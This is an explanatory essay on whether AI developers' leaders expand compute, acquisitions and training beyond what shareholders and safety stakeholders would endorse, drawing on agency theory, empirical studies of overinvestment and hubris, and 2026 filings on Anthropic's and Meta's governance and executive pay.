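# Do the leaders of AI developers expand further than shareholders and safety stakeholders would endorse?

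## Who decides, who must approve, and what counts as going too far

AI developers are companies that build large AI models, the software behind chatbots, coding assistants and autonomous agents. Each company's leadership is a small group made up of the chief executive, the founders and some senior executives. They decide how much computing power to buy, which other companies to take over and how capable the next model will be. Shareholders provide much of the money. Safety stakeholders are a wider group who bear part of the risk, and some of them have the job of limiting it. They are the developer's own safety staff, any trustees who guard its mission, its safety committees, regulators and the members of the public exposed to the risk.

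Overreach means expanding further than a named group endorses. The group has to be named because shareholders and safety stakeholders want different things, and a leader can satisfy one while defying the other. A group endorses an expansion if it approved it, or would approve it if asked and given the relevant facts. Most of the difficulty is in judging what a group would approve, since leaders seldom ask.

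### The decisions at issue

The developer first trains a more capable model by running enormous amounts of data through it on thousands of chips, for weeks or months, and adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until it performs better. Some risks arise before release, because a thief can copy the weights and the developer's own staff can use the model internally. OpenAI's safety policy reflects this. It requires safeguards before release for a model whose capabilities it rates "High", and during development for one it rates "Critical", according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that helped to invent such policies.

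Releasing the model is a separate decision. A developer can give access to a few partners or to everyone and withdraw it later, but it cannot take back weights it has published for anyone to download.

AI developers usually have to contract for computing power years before they need it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Anthropic also agreed to pay a rival developer, SpaceXAI, up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's total commitments of this kind at roughly $800 billion. Six months of SpaceXAI payments at the full rate come to $18.6 billion, more than the $16.3 billion of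 revenue that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. Revenue was rising quickly (Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone), so Anthropic may easily be able to afford the contract. But the contract is still a bet on growth, and future shareholders and directors will inherit the risk.

The last decision is whether to buy other companies for their staff, technology, data or customers. American company law normally gives the target's shareholders a vote on a merger, but the buyer's shareholders often don't get one unless the buyer pays with a large block of new shares.

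In practice, decisions about computing power and acquisitions, which concern shareholders, are hard to separate from decisions about training and release, which concern safety stakeholders. The chips a developer orders this year provide the means to train a more dangerous model next year, and a company that owes $3.1 billion a month will find it expensive to hold back a finished model.

### The agency problem

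Economists have a standard account of why people who run a company might not do what its owners want, best known from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Its epigraph is Adam Smith's 1776 remark that directors who manage other people's money will not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. The paper defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always act in the principal's. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), the central idea is that people pursue their own objectives, and the resulting conflicts impose costs that organisations have to manage.

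Jensen and Meckling counted three agency costs. The principal spends money on monitoring, which includes budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as observation. The agent spends money on bonding, which guarantees that he will not do certain harmful things. The residual loss is whatever divergence remains between the agent's decisions and the principal's interests after both.

An owner-manager who holds all the shares bears the full cost of any company money he spends on his own comfort. If he sells 5% of the company, each dollar he spends this way costs him only 95 cents, so he spends a little more. The cost to him keeps falling as his stake shrinks.

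Jensen and Meckling's 1976 paper makes the simplifying assumption that outsiders' shares carry no votes. This was an abstraction at the time, but it now comes close to describing some founder-controlled technology companies. The paper does not, however, explain over-expansion. The private gains in it are perquisites such as office furnishings, friendly staff and "a larger than optimal computer to play with". Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict was probably that a manager with a small stake loses the incentive to search out profitable ventures, and may avoid new technologies because learning about them is too much trouble. An agency problem can therefore leave a company too small or too timid. Explaining overreach at AI developers requires the further claim that leaders gain from size itself (empire building) or sincerely overrate what size will bring (managerial hubris).

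### Shares, votes and company forms

An ordinary share carries both a claim on the company's economic value and a vote. A company with dual-class stock issues some shares with many votes each and others with one vote or none, so its founders can sell most of the economic value and keep control. The gap between a person's share of the votes and their share of the economic value is called the ownership wedge, and it can be very wide. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of a stock-market listing, provides for a founders' share with 50.1% of the general votes and no economic rights. The founders may well own valuable ordinary shares too, but this voting power doesn't depend on them. In Jensen and Meckling's analysis, a leader's incentives depend on their economic stake, while the power to act on those incentives comes from votes. A wide wedge should therefore worry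 outside shareholders, because it can give a leader with a small stake a lot of control.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter covers for-profit companies whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding document. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The directors' duty is loose, because any informed and disinterested decision satisfies it unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the benefit is meant to serve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth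 at least $2 million if that is less.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for which safeguards a model's capabilities require, and who decides. METR found twelve in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, but only six did both. The wording also varies. Meta committed to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk, whereas xAI described procedures that it "may utilize".

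Most of these frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. Governor Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and the Attorney General enforces it (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation (TFAIA, SB 53)*, 2025). A developer can face a civil penalty for failing to follow its own framework, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

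### A worked example with three preferred scales

Shareholders, safety stakeholders and a leader can all be rational and still want different amounts of expansion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let *s* be the scale of the expansion, such as the number of chips ordered or the size of the next training run.

Suppose a company of scale *s* is worth 10*s* − *s*²/2 to its shareholders. Each further unit of scale then adds 10 − *s*. This gain starts near 10 and shrinks as the best uses run out, and past *s* = 10 further growth reduces the company's value. Shareholders therefore prefer a scale of 10, where the company is worth 50 to them.

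Suppose each unit of scale also imposes harm of 3 on people outside the company. Subtracting 3*s* from the shareholders' value gives 7*s* − *s*²/2, which peaks at *s* = 7. A fairly generous safety stakeholder, who counts the wealth the company creates as well as the harm, would choose that scale, while someone who counted only the harm would choose zero.

The leader owns a fraction *a* of the company's value and also enjoys a private gain of *b* for each unit of scale, perhaps in pay or prestige. The leader maximises *a*(10*s* − *s*²/2) + *bs*. Setting the gain from one more unit to zero gives *a*(10 − *s*) + *b* = 0, and so

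*s* = 10 + *b*/*a*.

With 2% of the value and a private gain of 0.04 per unit, the leader chooses 10 + 0.04/0.02 = 12. With 10% of the value and the same private gain, the leader chooses 10 + 0.04/0.10 = 10.4.

Another leader has no private gain but is overconfident. This leader believes the value is 13*s* − *s*²/2 and so chooses *s* = 13 in good faith.

| Who chooses | Scale chosen | True value to shareholders | Value after outside harm |
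|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stakeholders | 7 | 45.5 | 24.5 |
| Shareholders | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Leader with 10% ownership | 10.4 | 49.92 | 18.72 |
| Leader with 2% ownership | 12 | 48 | 12 |
| Overconfident leader | 13 | 45.5 | 6.5 |

A private gain too small to notice in the company's accounts is enough to move the leader from 10 to 12, a fifth beyond what shareholders want, because the leader bears so little of the loss. The move costs the company 2, of which a leader with a 2% stake bears 0.04, and it brings the leader a private gain of 0.08.

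The usual remedy is to give leaders more shares, which works against shareholders' grievances. Raising the stake from 2% to 10% cuts the excess from 2 units to 0.4. It helps safety stakeholders much less. The distance from their preferred 7 falls from 5 units to 3.4, and even a leader who owned the entire company would stop at 10.04. The last 3 units come from harm to people who own no shares, which even a leader who served the shareholders perfectly would impose. More shares also don't restrain an overconfident leader, who chooses 13 at any level of ownership because the fraction *a* cancels out of the calculation. Only better information or someone with the power to refuse will bring that choice down.

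A leader can also expand further than safety stakeholders want but less than shareholders want. If the leader settles on 8, safety stakeholders can object that this is one unit too many, and shareholders can object that it is two units too few and costs them 2. Stopping at 7, as the safety stakeholders want, would cost the shareholders 4.5, the same amount they lose when the overconfident leader expands to 13. An investor with purely financial interests therefore has equal reason to object to 7 and to 13. A public benefit corporation's directors could probably defend 7, 8 or 10 in court, since Delaware's statute requires a balance but does not specify where it lies.

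Anthropic's presentation to investors in October 2026 shows something close to this conflict. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, pointed out that the company wants shareholders' money for a race towards more autonomous systems while conceding that safety may not keep up with what those systems can do. In the filing, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that AI progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that this could hurt the business through safety incidents, regulation or damage to its reputation. The shareholders' curve already includes harm that comes back to the company in those ways. The 3 per unit is the harm that does not come back to the company. If courts or regulators made the developer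 pay for all of it, shareholders would want 7 as well.

The example leaves out several complications. Harm from AI may stay at zero for a long while and then become catastrophic, rather than growing in a straight line. The example also follows Jensen and Meckling in assuming that outside owners care only about their wealth, although some shareholders would accept a lower return to avoid harm to others, or to themselves as members of the public. Rivals can also change the shareholders' curve if a developer that stays small loses its market.

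The most contested number is the harm that expansion does to outsiders. Anthropic presents its listing as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. If a careful developer at the frontier displaces a careless one, its expansion could impose a harm of less than 3 per unit, or even benefit outsiders, and the case for stopping at 7 would no longer hold. Many disputes about whether a leader has overreached are really about the size of this harm, and studying the leader's pay or shareholding can't settle them.

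### What counts as evidence of endorsement

Anyone judging whether a leader has overreached has to infer what scale shareholders or safety stakeholders would prefer. Some kinds of evidence for this are much better than others.

Binding votes are the strongest evidence of what a group endorses, because the group answered a specific question and its answer settled the matter. But where founders hold most of the votes, a resolution can pass even if every outside shareholder opposes it, so the split among shareholders with no tie to the leadership is a better measure than the total. Binding votes are also rare on the decisions at issue. Shareholders elect directors and approve some mergers and changes to the company's founding documents, but they do not vote on training runs, releases or chip contracts.

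Advisory votes come next. American listed companies must periodically let shareholders vote on executive pay, for instance, but the board may ignore the result. Most proposals that shareholders put forward are also only requests. These votes are specific and produce a count, but they are weaker because a shareholder can register a protest knowing that the board need not act on it.

Charters and published commitments rank third. They predate the decision, so nobody could have tailored them to excuse it, but they are general, and the leadership often played a large part in drafting them. They are still the best evidence available for most safety stakeholders, since the public exposed to the risks has no vote. A safety framework records what the developer offered, which may fall well short of what safety stakeholders would have accepted. Breaking it is therefore good evidence of overreach against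 those stakeholders, but keeping to it is poor evidence that they approve.

Surveys can reach people whom nobody else consults, such as employees or the general public. But respondents face no consequences for their answers, the answers depend on how the question is worded, and few respondents have the knowledge of the relevant facts that the definition of endorsement requires.

The last measure is how share prices react. If a company's shares drop when it announces an acquisition, traders have probably lowered their estimate of what the company is worth, but they may also be reacting to other news that day. A developer whose shares don't trade publicly has no daily price. Share prices also don't measure what safety stakeholders want, and could easily rise on news of a release that the safety staff opposed.

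Leaders sometimes also argue that investors knew the terms when they bought. The reasoning comes from Jensen and Meckling, who proved that if buyers correctly anticipate how a manager will behave once his stake has shrunk, they pay only what the shares will be worth given that behaviour, so the seller bears the whole cost of the expected misconduct. This is a serious reply to a shareholder who bought into a founder-controlled company with the voting terms printed on the cover of the prospectus. But the buyer accepted a price based on the information available then, and a later decision can go well beyond anything that price allowed for. The argument also doesn't apply to people outside the company, who bought no shares and so got no discount for the risk.

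### Never asked, refused, or the rule changed

How much anyone can conclude from a leader acting without approval depends partly on why there was no approval. Many leaders never asked for it. That is often proper, because chip contracts and training runs fall within management's ordinary authority, and a company that put each one to a vote could not function. But a critic must then infer what the shareholders or the safety committee would have said. That inference has to rest on the weaker kinds of evidence, so it deserves less confidence.

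Other leaders asked for approval and were refused. If they went ahead anyway, this is the clearest case of overreach, because the refusal shows what the group wanted on a known date and given known facts. An assessment should also check whether the body that refused had the authority to decide or only to advise. A leader who stopped after being refused has not overreached, and the episode is evidence that the approval requirement works.

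Leaders are hardest to judge when they have changed the rule. A developer can rewrite its safety framework, amend its charter or replace the directors who objected, and its expansion then complies with every rule in force. Rewriting a framework is not in itself suspicious, and all twelve of the policies in METR's survey provide for their own revision. But a law that penalises a developer for breaking its own framework restricts the developer less once it has loosened the text. It is therefore sensible to judge the decision against the old rule as well as the new one, and to find out who approved the change and what they knew. Dropping a threshold in the week that a finished model fails the test is more suspicious than dropping it because the developer's own research showed the test to be useless.

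## Why managers expand firms: the theories and their evidence

A leader who expands further than shareholders want may be an empire builder or may be overconfident. Economists have argued since the 1950s over which explanation fits managers better, and some of their evidence suggests many managers would rather not expand at all. An overseer needs to know which kind of leader they face, because a remedy that restrains one may have no effect on another.

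### Growth as the managers' own goal

William Baumol proposed in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959) that large companies try to maximise sales instead of profit. They need enough profit to keep shareholders content and pay for future growth, but beyond that their managers will give up profit for more revenue. Baumol thought that executives' pay followed the size of a business more closely than its profits, and that bankers, distributors and employees all treat a company worse when its sales are shrinking.

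The company in the earlier example is worth 10*s* − *s*²/2 to its shareholders at scale *s*, with a peak of 50 at *s* = 10. Suppose that scale means sales and that shareholders won't interfere as long as the company is worth at least 42 to them. Baumol's manager picks the largest scale that meets this minimum, which is *s* = 14. The company is then worth 8 less to shareholders than at its peak.

A fixed cost affects this manager differently from one who maximises value. If a new tax takes the same 3.5 from the company at every scale, the best scale for shareholders is still 10. But Baumol's manager now has to earn 45.5 before tax to leave the shareholders with 42, and so cuts the scale from 14 to 13.

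The only restraint on Baumol's manager is therefore the minimum profit that shareholders insist on. Many investors in AI developers set a very low minimum, because they will tolerate years of losses in the hope of enormous returns.

Robin Marris proposed a different restraint on growth in *The Economic Theory of 'Managerial' Capitalism* (1964). He assumed that managers want their company to grow quickly but also want to keep their jobs. To grow quickly, a company has to retain profits it could have paid as dividends and expand into products and markets with lower returns. Past some point, both lower the share price relative to the value of the company's assets, which Marris called the valuation ratio. If the ratio falls far enough, an outsider can buy control cheaply and dismiss the managers. Managers therefore expand the company as fast as they can without provoking a takeover.

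Marris's theory implies that managers who cannot be removed by takeover should expand their firms faster. At AI developers, founders who hold most of the votes, as Anthropic's would under its planned share structure, can reject any hostile bid, so the threat of takeover would hardly restrain them.

Oliver Williamson's *The Economics of Discretionary Behavior* (1964) argues that managers get satisfaction from particular expenses, such as a large staff, perks and investment projects beyond those the business needs. If so, such spending should grow in good years and shrink sharply in bad ones, with little effect on output. Williamson described companies that cut their head-office staff heavily after profits fell and went on producing much as before. Jensen and Meckling's manager with the oversized computer would fit this theory well, as would a research chief who enjoys running a bigger cluster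 of chips than the research requires.

In all three theories, managers know they are spending the owners' money on themselves. None of the theories explains very well why some companies have so much more money to spend this way than others.

### Spare cash and the discipline of debt

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, gave three reasons why managers expand their companies beyond the best size. Growth gives them more resources to control. Their pay tends to rise with sales. And companies that reward middle managers with promotions instead of bonuses need growth to create new positions. Managers also have a reason not to return cash to shareholders. A company that has paid out its cash must ask investors for more to fund its next project, and they may examine the plan and refuse.

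The danger is greatest in companies with a lot of free cash flow, which Jensen defined as the cash left after funding every project with a positive net present value. A project has a positive net present value if its expected returns, discounted for time and risk, exceed its cost.

Company accounts use "free cash flow" to mean operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, which can be negative when free cash flow in Jensen's sense is positive. Suppose a developer earns 100 from its operations and has worthwhile projects that cost 60, but its leader borrows 30 and invests 130. The accounts will show free cash flow of −30. Jensen's measure subtracts only the cost of the worthwhile projects, so it is 40, and the leader has wasted that 40 and the borrowed 30. The accounting figure subtracts all investment, including any that is wasteful, so a negative figure does not show that the leader avoided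 overinvesting.

Jensen's remedy was debt. A board can promise higher dividends and later cut them, but a company that fails to pay its lenders can end up in bankruptcy court. Regular interest payments therefore leave managers with less cash to spend. The remedy works only if the company passes the borrowed money on to shareholders, for instance by buying back their shares. If managers keep it, borrowing gives them more to spend.

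Share prices were broadly consistent with this. In the studies Jensen summarised, shares rose by 21.9% over two days when companies exchanged debt for common stock, which commits future cash to lenders without raising new money. They fell by 9.9% when companies did the reverse. Shares also tended to fall when companies sold new debt for cash, although some of those falls were too small to distinguish from chance.

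Debt that pays for data centres is therefore not the kind Jensen recommended. A long contract for computing power is even less like it, because it commits the developer's future cash to the expansion itself.

Jensen's main case was the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the companies expanded. Then consumption fell, exploration costs and interest rates rose, and the industry had too much capacity while its profits were still high. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, or 28% of the total for the 200 companies in a business magazine's survey. They kept spending heavily on exploration, although by the estimates Jensen cited, each dollar spent brought in future cash worth at most 90 cents, and in some cases less than 60. They also bought retailers, mining companies and an office-equipment maker, which were among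 the least successful acquisitions of the decade.

Investors seem to have noticed. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' shares tended to fall when they announced more exploration spending and to rise when they announced less. Other industrial companies' shares, by contrast, rose when they announced more investment.

The oil companies earned high profits on their existing reserves while losing money exploring for new ones. An overseer of an AI developer could similarly mistake high profits on existing models for evidence that the next data centre will pay for itself.

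Takeovers eventually forced the oil industry to shrink. Three big oil mergers brought shareholders more than $17 billion, by Jensen's count. He was writing during a takeover boom, when American deals totaled about $180 billion a year, according to his later paper *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*. He regarded hostile bidders as a large part of the solution to overexpansion, but overseers of a founder-controlled AI developer can't rely on them.

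Jensen thought debt would matter less at fast-growing companies with many profitable projects and no free cash flow, because they regularly have to raise money from investors, who can judge the projects each time. His theory therefore applies most directly to established technology companies that can pay for AI out of their profits from advertising or cloud computing. A developer that raises new money every year faces regular scrutiny, but this restrains it only if investors can see what they are paying for and are willing to refuse.

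Jensen supported his theory with cases and other people's studies that he picked to illustrate it. Later researchers tested it more systematically. *Free Cash Flow and Stockholder Gains in Going Private Transactions* (1989) covers 263 companies that buyers took off the stock market between 1980 and 1987, and reports that companies with more undistributed cash flow were significantly more likely to go private. Jensen would expect this if buyers were profiting by ending waste.

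### Measuring overinvestment

Scott Richardson tried in 2006 to measure the waste directly from the accounts of listed American companies. His method has four steps:

1. Add up what a company spends on capital expenditure, acquisitions and research, and subtract what it receives from selling assets.
2. Subtract the spending needed to maintain existing assets, using depreciation and amortisation as the estimate. The average company invested 13.1% of its assets in a year, and 5.7 percentage points of this went on maintenance.
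3. Predict how much new investment is normal for a company with the same growth prospects, debt, cash, size, age, industry and past investment. Anything above the prediction counts as overinvestment.
4. Calculate free cash flow as the operating cash left after maintenance and the predicted investment, and see how much of it went into overinvestment.

Richardson estimated that companies with positive free cash flow spent about 20% of it on overinvestment. Overinvestment was concentrated in the companies with the most free cash flow, and companies with activist shareholders seemed to overinvest less. This is a more moderate picture than the oil industry suggests.

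Bergstresser (2006), in *Discussion of "Overinvestment of free cash flow"*, accepted that companies' investment depends too much on their current cash flow but was not convinced by Richardson's explanation. Investment may follow cash because managers waste money they don't have to raise from investors. It may also follow cash because outside finance is so expensive that a company can only afford its good projects when it has its own cash. In that case, the company invests too little when it is short of cash and about the right amount when it isn't. To distinguish these explanations, Bergstresser pointed to earlier work that used managers' shareholdings, since managers who own more of the company have less reason to waste its cash.

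Richardson's method has another weakness that matters for AI. Because he estimated normal investment from what companies invested, overinvestment averages zero across his sample by construction. If every large AI developer is building too much, comparing them with one another will make them all look roughly normal. The method can identify a developer that stands out from its peers, but judging the whole group requires another standard, such as the returns the investment eventually earns.

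### Hubris and the winner's curse

The theories so far assume that the leader is at least somewhat selfish. Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, explained overpayment without that assumption. His explanation builds on the winner's curse, which Thaler (1988) illustrated with oil companies bidding for drilling rights. The rights are worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much oil is in the ground. The experts' estimates are right on average, but some are much too high and others much too low. The companies with the highest estimates bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated the oil.

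In a takeover, the target's share price makes this worse. Suppose a company's shares are worth 100 in total and trade at that price, and a merger would add nothing. Five potential bidders value it at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, which is correct on average. The bidders at 80 and 90 drop out because the shareholders won't sell for less than the market price. The bidder at 100 has no reason to offer a premium. Only the two who have overestimated the target will bid, and the winner could easily pay 111 for something worth 100. Hubris leads a bidder to trust its high estimate when a sensible bidder would suspect it was too high.

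In the pure version of Roll's hypothesis, a takeover creates no value and only moves money from the bidder's shareholders to the target's. The bidder's leader isn't cheating anyone and may even have bought more of the company's shares out of enthusiasm, so the hypothesis is hard to test with the usual data on pay and ownership.

*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) measured chief executives' overconfidence by how long they held their stock options, using a sample of 394 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. The options let executives buy company shares at a fixed exercise price within a set period, usually ten years. An ordinary investor should hold an option for as long as possible, but a chief executive's salary, reputation and savings already depend on the company. Once the share price has risen enough, a cautious executive should therefore exercise the options,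 sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they had at least once held an option into its final year even though the shares were at least 40% above the exercise price.

These chief executives made an acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years, or about 16%, while the others did so in 343 of 3,249, or about 11%. Malmendier and Tate reported this as 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. At Colgate-Palmolive, for example, the chief executive until 1984 never held an option until it expired and made no acquisitions in the years studied, while his successor did hold options that long and made four acquisitions in 11 years. The relationship held when Malmendier and Tate compared different chief executives of the same company and controlled for the company's size, cash flow and investment opportunities.

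Investors also reacted worse to the overconfident executives' deals. Their companies' shares lost 0.90% on average over the three days around an announcement, compared with 0.12% for other acquirers.

The options also help to separate hubris from empire building. A chief executive who knew that his acquisitions were destroying value would want to own as little of the company as possible and would exercise his options early. Malmendier and Tate also considered whether executives held on because they had good inside information or liked risk. Most would have done better by selling and diversifying, which counts against inside information, and a liking for risk does not easily explain why they preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash. Executives whom the business press described as "confident" or "optimistic" also tended to hold their options for longer, and the main results were similar when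 Malmendier and Tate used press descriptions instead of options.

The evidence is weaker for the prediction that overconfidence leads to more acquisitions mainly in companies with plenty of their own cash. The reasoning is that an overconfident leader thinks investors undervalue the company, and so dislikes selling shares to pay for a deal. The odds of an acquisition under an overconfident chief executive were 1.97 times as high in cash-rich companies and 1.55 times as high in other companies, compared with similar companies whose chief executive was not overconfident, but the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

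This method is difficult to apply to AI developers. Malmendier and Tate's sample left out newly listed companies, whose insiders often can't sell for a period after the listing. Shares in a private company are hard to sell at any time. A founder who hasn't sold may be overconfident or may not have had the chance. Founders' decisions once they are free to sell, such as in a company-organised share sale or after the restrictions end, are better evidence.

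*The Hubris Hypothesis* (2017) describes two direct tests for overbidding in takeover contests and concludes that overbidding exists. Roll's explanation requires overbidding, but an empire builder who wants the target badly enough will also overbid.

### How much shareholders lose on acquisitions

The largest losses came in the boom of the late 1990s. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, estimated that acquiring companies' shareholders lost $240 billion around the announcements of deals made from 1998 to 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. In the whole of the 1980s they had lost $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar. The sellers' gains more than offset the buyers' losses in the 1980s, but Moeller and colleagues found that in 1998–2001 the buyers lost $134 billion more than the sellers gained.

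A small number of deals by companies with extremely high valuations caused the total loss, and without them acquirers' shareholders would have gained. Some of the loss probably had little to do with the acquisitions themselves. The losses were so large compared with the prices paid that Moeller and colleagues thought investors were also lowering their opinion of the buyer's existing business. A company that agrees to an expensive purchase may reveal that its own growth is slowing, or that its managers think its shares are overpriced.

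Losses also depend on whether the target is listed. *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of earlier work by the same researchers, puts the loss on buying listed companies at 5.9 cents per dollar spent. Buyers of private companies gained on average, although a few huge losses in the late 1990s made the total negative. *Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in M&A*, a working paper on mergers and acquisitions, notes that this pattern fits Roll's hypothesis. A listed target's market price screens out low bids, so the remaining errors are bids that are too high, but a private target has no such price. AI developers often buy private start-ups, so neither 12 cents nor 5.9 cents per dollar is a safe estimate of their losses.

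In *Hubris, Learning, and M&A Decisions*, Aktas, de Bodt and Roll showed that a rational but risk-averse chief executive would bid more aggressively over a series of deals, giving more of the expected gain to the target's shareholders each time in order to win. They therefore disagreed with some researchers who had taken falling returns from one deal to the next as a sign that a chief executive cannot learn. Roll proposed the hubris hypothesis, so his warning against an easy way of confirming it is a good reason to take the paper seriously.

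Acquirers' losses are therefore good evidence that some leaders expand further than shareholders would want, but they do little to explain why. The same losses could result from a leader wanting a bigger company or misjudging the target.

### Managers who expand too little, or who can be trusted

If Marris was right, managers who no longer fear a takeover should expand faster. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested something close to this in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003) and found the opposite. In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Each law protected companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare factories in the same state, facing the same local economy, whose parent companies had different levels of protection.

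The protected companies built fewer new plants and closed fewer old ones. They paid their workers more, especially white-collar staff, while productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the typical manager would rather avoid difficult decisions than build an empire. Unaccountable managers can therefore hurt shareholders without expanding the firm.

The finding is strong evidence about the managers of established manufacturers, and it should lower confidence that freedom from takeovers generally leads to overexpansion. It is less informative about people who founded an AI developer to build the most capable systems in the world, because few of them were probably looking for a quiet life. It may become more relevant when the founders retire and professional managers inherit their protection from takeovers.

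Stewardship theory goes further and questions whether managers are selfish. James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson set it out in *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997). A steward gets more satisfaction from serving the organisation than from serving himself, and will cooperate even when he could gain by not doing so. Tight controls can then do harm, because a steward whose board treats him as a potential cheat may become frustrated and start to behave like one. Davis and his colleagues thought that whether a manager is a steward depends on the person and the organisation's culture.

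Leaders of AI developers often describe themselves as people who took on a dangerous technology so that less careful people wouldn't control it. They may well be sincere, but meaning well isn't enough to show that they expand only as far as others would endorse. Stewardship is loyalty to an organisation or its purpose, and a loyal steward can still go further than shareholders or safety stakeholders would like. He may spend more than shareholders want if he puts the mission first, or accept more risk to the public than safety stakeholders would if he puts the company first. He can also be wrong about what the organisation needs, in which case he looks from outside much like a leader with hubris.

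### Telling the motives apart at an AI developer

Any of these motives can lead to the same chip order or acquisition, so an overseer learns more from how a leader responds when circumstances change than from the purchase itself. A fall in cash is probably the least informative change, because nearly everyone cuts back when money is short. The oil companies might have cut back because they had less money to waste, and Bergstresser's cash-starved companies because they had to. An overseer can learn a little from what the leader cuts first and whether he would sell shares to keep building.

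Bad news about expected returns is more useful for distinguishing empire building from overconfidence, because an overconfident leader disputes it, while an empire builder may believe it and keep expanding. The difference should show in internal forecasts and in what the leader does with his own shares. A leader who tells investors that the next model will be very profitable while selling every share he can is unlikely to be overconfident.

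Giving a leader a larger economic stake in the company, without more votes, is the clearest way to tell the motives apart. An empire builder should then expand less, a timid manager should expand more, and an overconfident leader should expand as much as before. But boards rarely change a leader's stake without changing other things too, so a clean comparison will be hard to find.

A leader who expands only out of fear of rivals should welcome an offer of a cap on expansion that those rivals would verifiably accept too.

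The table applies each theory to the leader of an AI developer. Most of its entries are inferences from theories about other industries. One leader can have several motives at once.

| Motive | Fall in cash | New debt | Bad news about returns | Larger personal stake | Offer of a mutual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales or growth (Baumol, Marris) | Cuts only enough to keep shareholders or raiders away | Cuts back if interest threatens the minimum profit | Continues while the minimum profit holds | Expands less | Resists, unless the limit protects the company's lead |
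| Enjoyable spending (Williamson) | Cuts staff and perquisites, with little loss of output | Makes the same cuts to pay the interest | Spends until profits actually fall | Spends less | Accepts if staff and budgets survive |
| Use of spare cash (Jensen) | Drops the weakest projects | Expands less if shareholders receive the proceeds, more if the company keeps them | Continues while the cash lasts | Expands less | Resists, because shareholders would ask for the unspent cash |
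| Hubris (Roll) | Delays projects to avoid selling shares at a price that seems too low | Borrows to expand if the terms seem fair | Disputes it and continues | No change, and keeps the shares willingly | Refuses if confident of winning |
| Quiet life (Bertrand and Mullainathan) | Puts off closures and redundancies | Avoids borrowing | Starts nothing new but is slow to close what is failing | Builds more | Accepts readily |
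| Stewardship (Davis and colleagues) | Protects the projects that matter most to the organisation | Borrows only for those projects | Cuts back | No change | Accepts if the limit serves the organisation's purpose |

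## What leaders gain from growth: pay, ownership and status

In the earlier example, how far a self-interested leader would expand depended on the fraction *a* of the company's value that the leader owned and the private gain *b* from each extra unit of scale. An overseer can often find *a* in company filings and work out part of *b*. Before each annual meeting, American listed companies publish a proxy statement covering executives' pay, shares and votes. A company about to list its shares discloses much the same in its prospectus. Private companies can keep all of this confidential.

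If the company became bigger without becoming more valuable, the leader's existing shares would gain nothing, but an award tied to revenue would still pay out. Votes matter because they determine whether anyone can stop the leader. Outside holdings matter because the company might do business with them, and pledges to give money away change what the leader's shares are worth to him personally.

### Pay and holdings at four developers

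According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, took a salary of $1 in 2025 and received no bonus or new shares. His total pay of $25.1 million consisted mostly of personal security and private flights. He therefore gains from growth mainly through the shares he already owns, about 13.5% of the company. Each dollar Meta wastes costs him about 13.5 cents, a much larger share of the loss than most hired chief executives would bear. He and his wife pledged in 2015 to give away 99% of their shares during their lives.

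Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $17.96 million in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). This included a salary of $654,167 and $9.26 million in restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares. The units would vest only if the company's registration for a stock-market listing took effect, which gave him a reason to take Anthropic public.

But his pay is tiny compared with the value of his shares. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that he owns about 240.6 million shares, worth almost $24 billion if the company is worth $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a 1% rise in the share price would bring him about 13 times his 2025 pay. The other six founders own similar amounts. After Anthropic listed in November 2026, an opinion column carried by NDTV put their fortunes at about $20 billion each.

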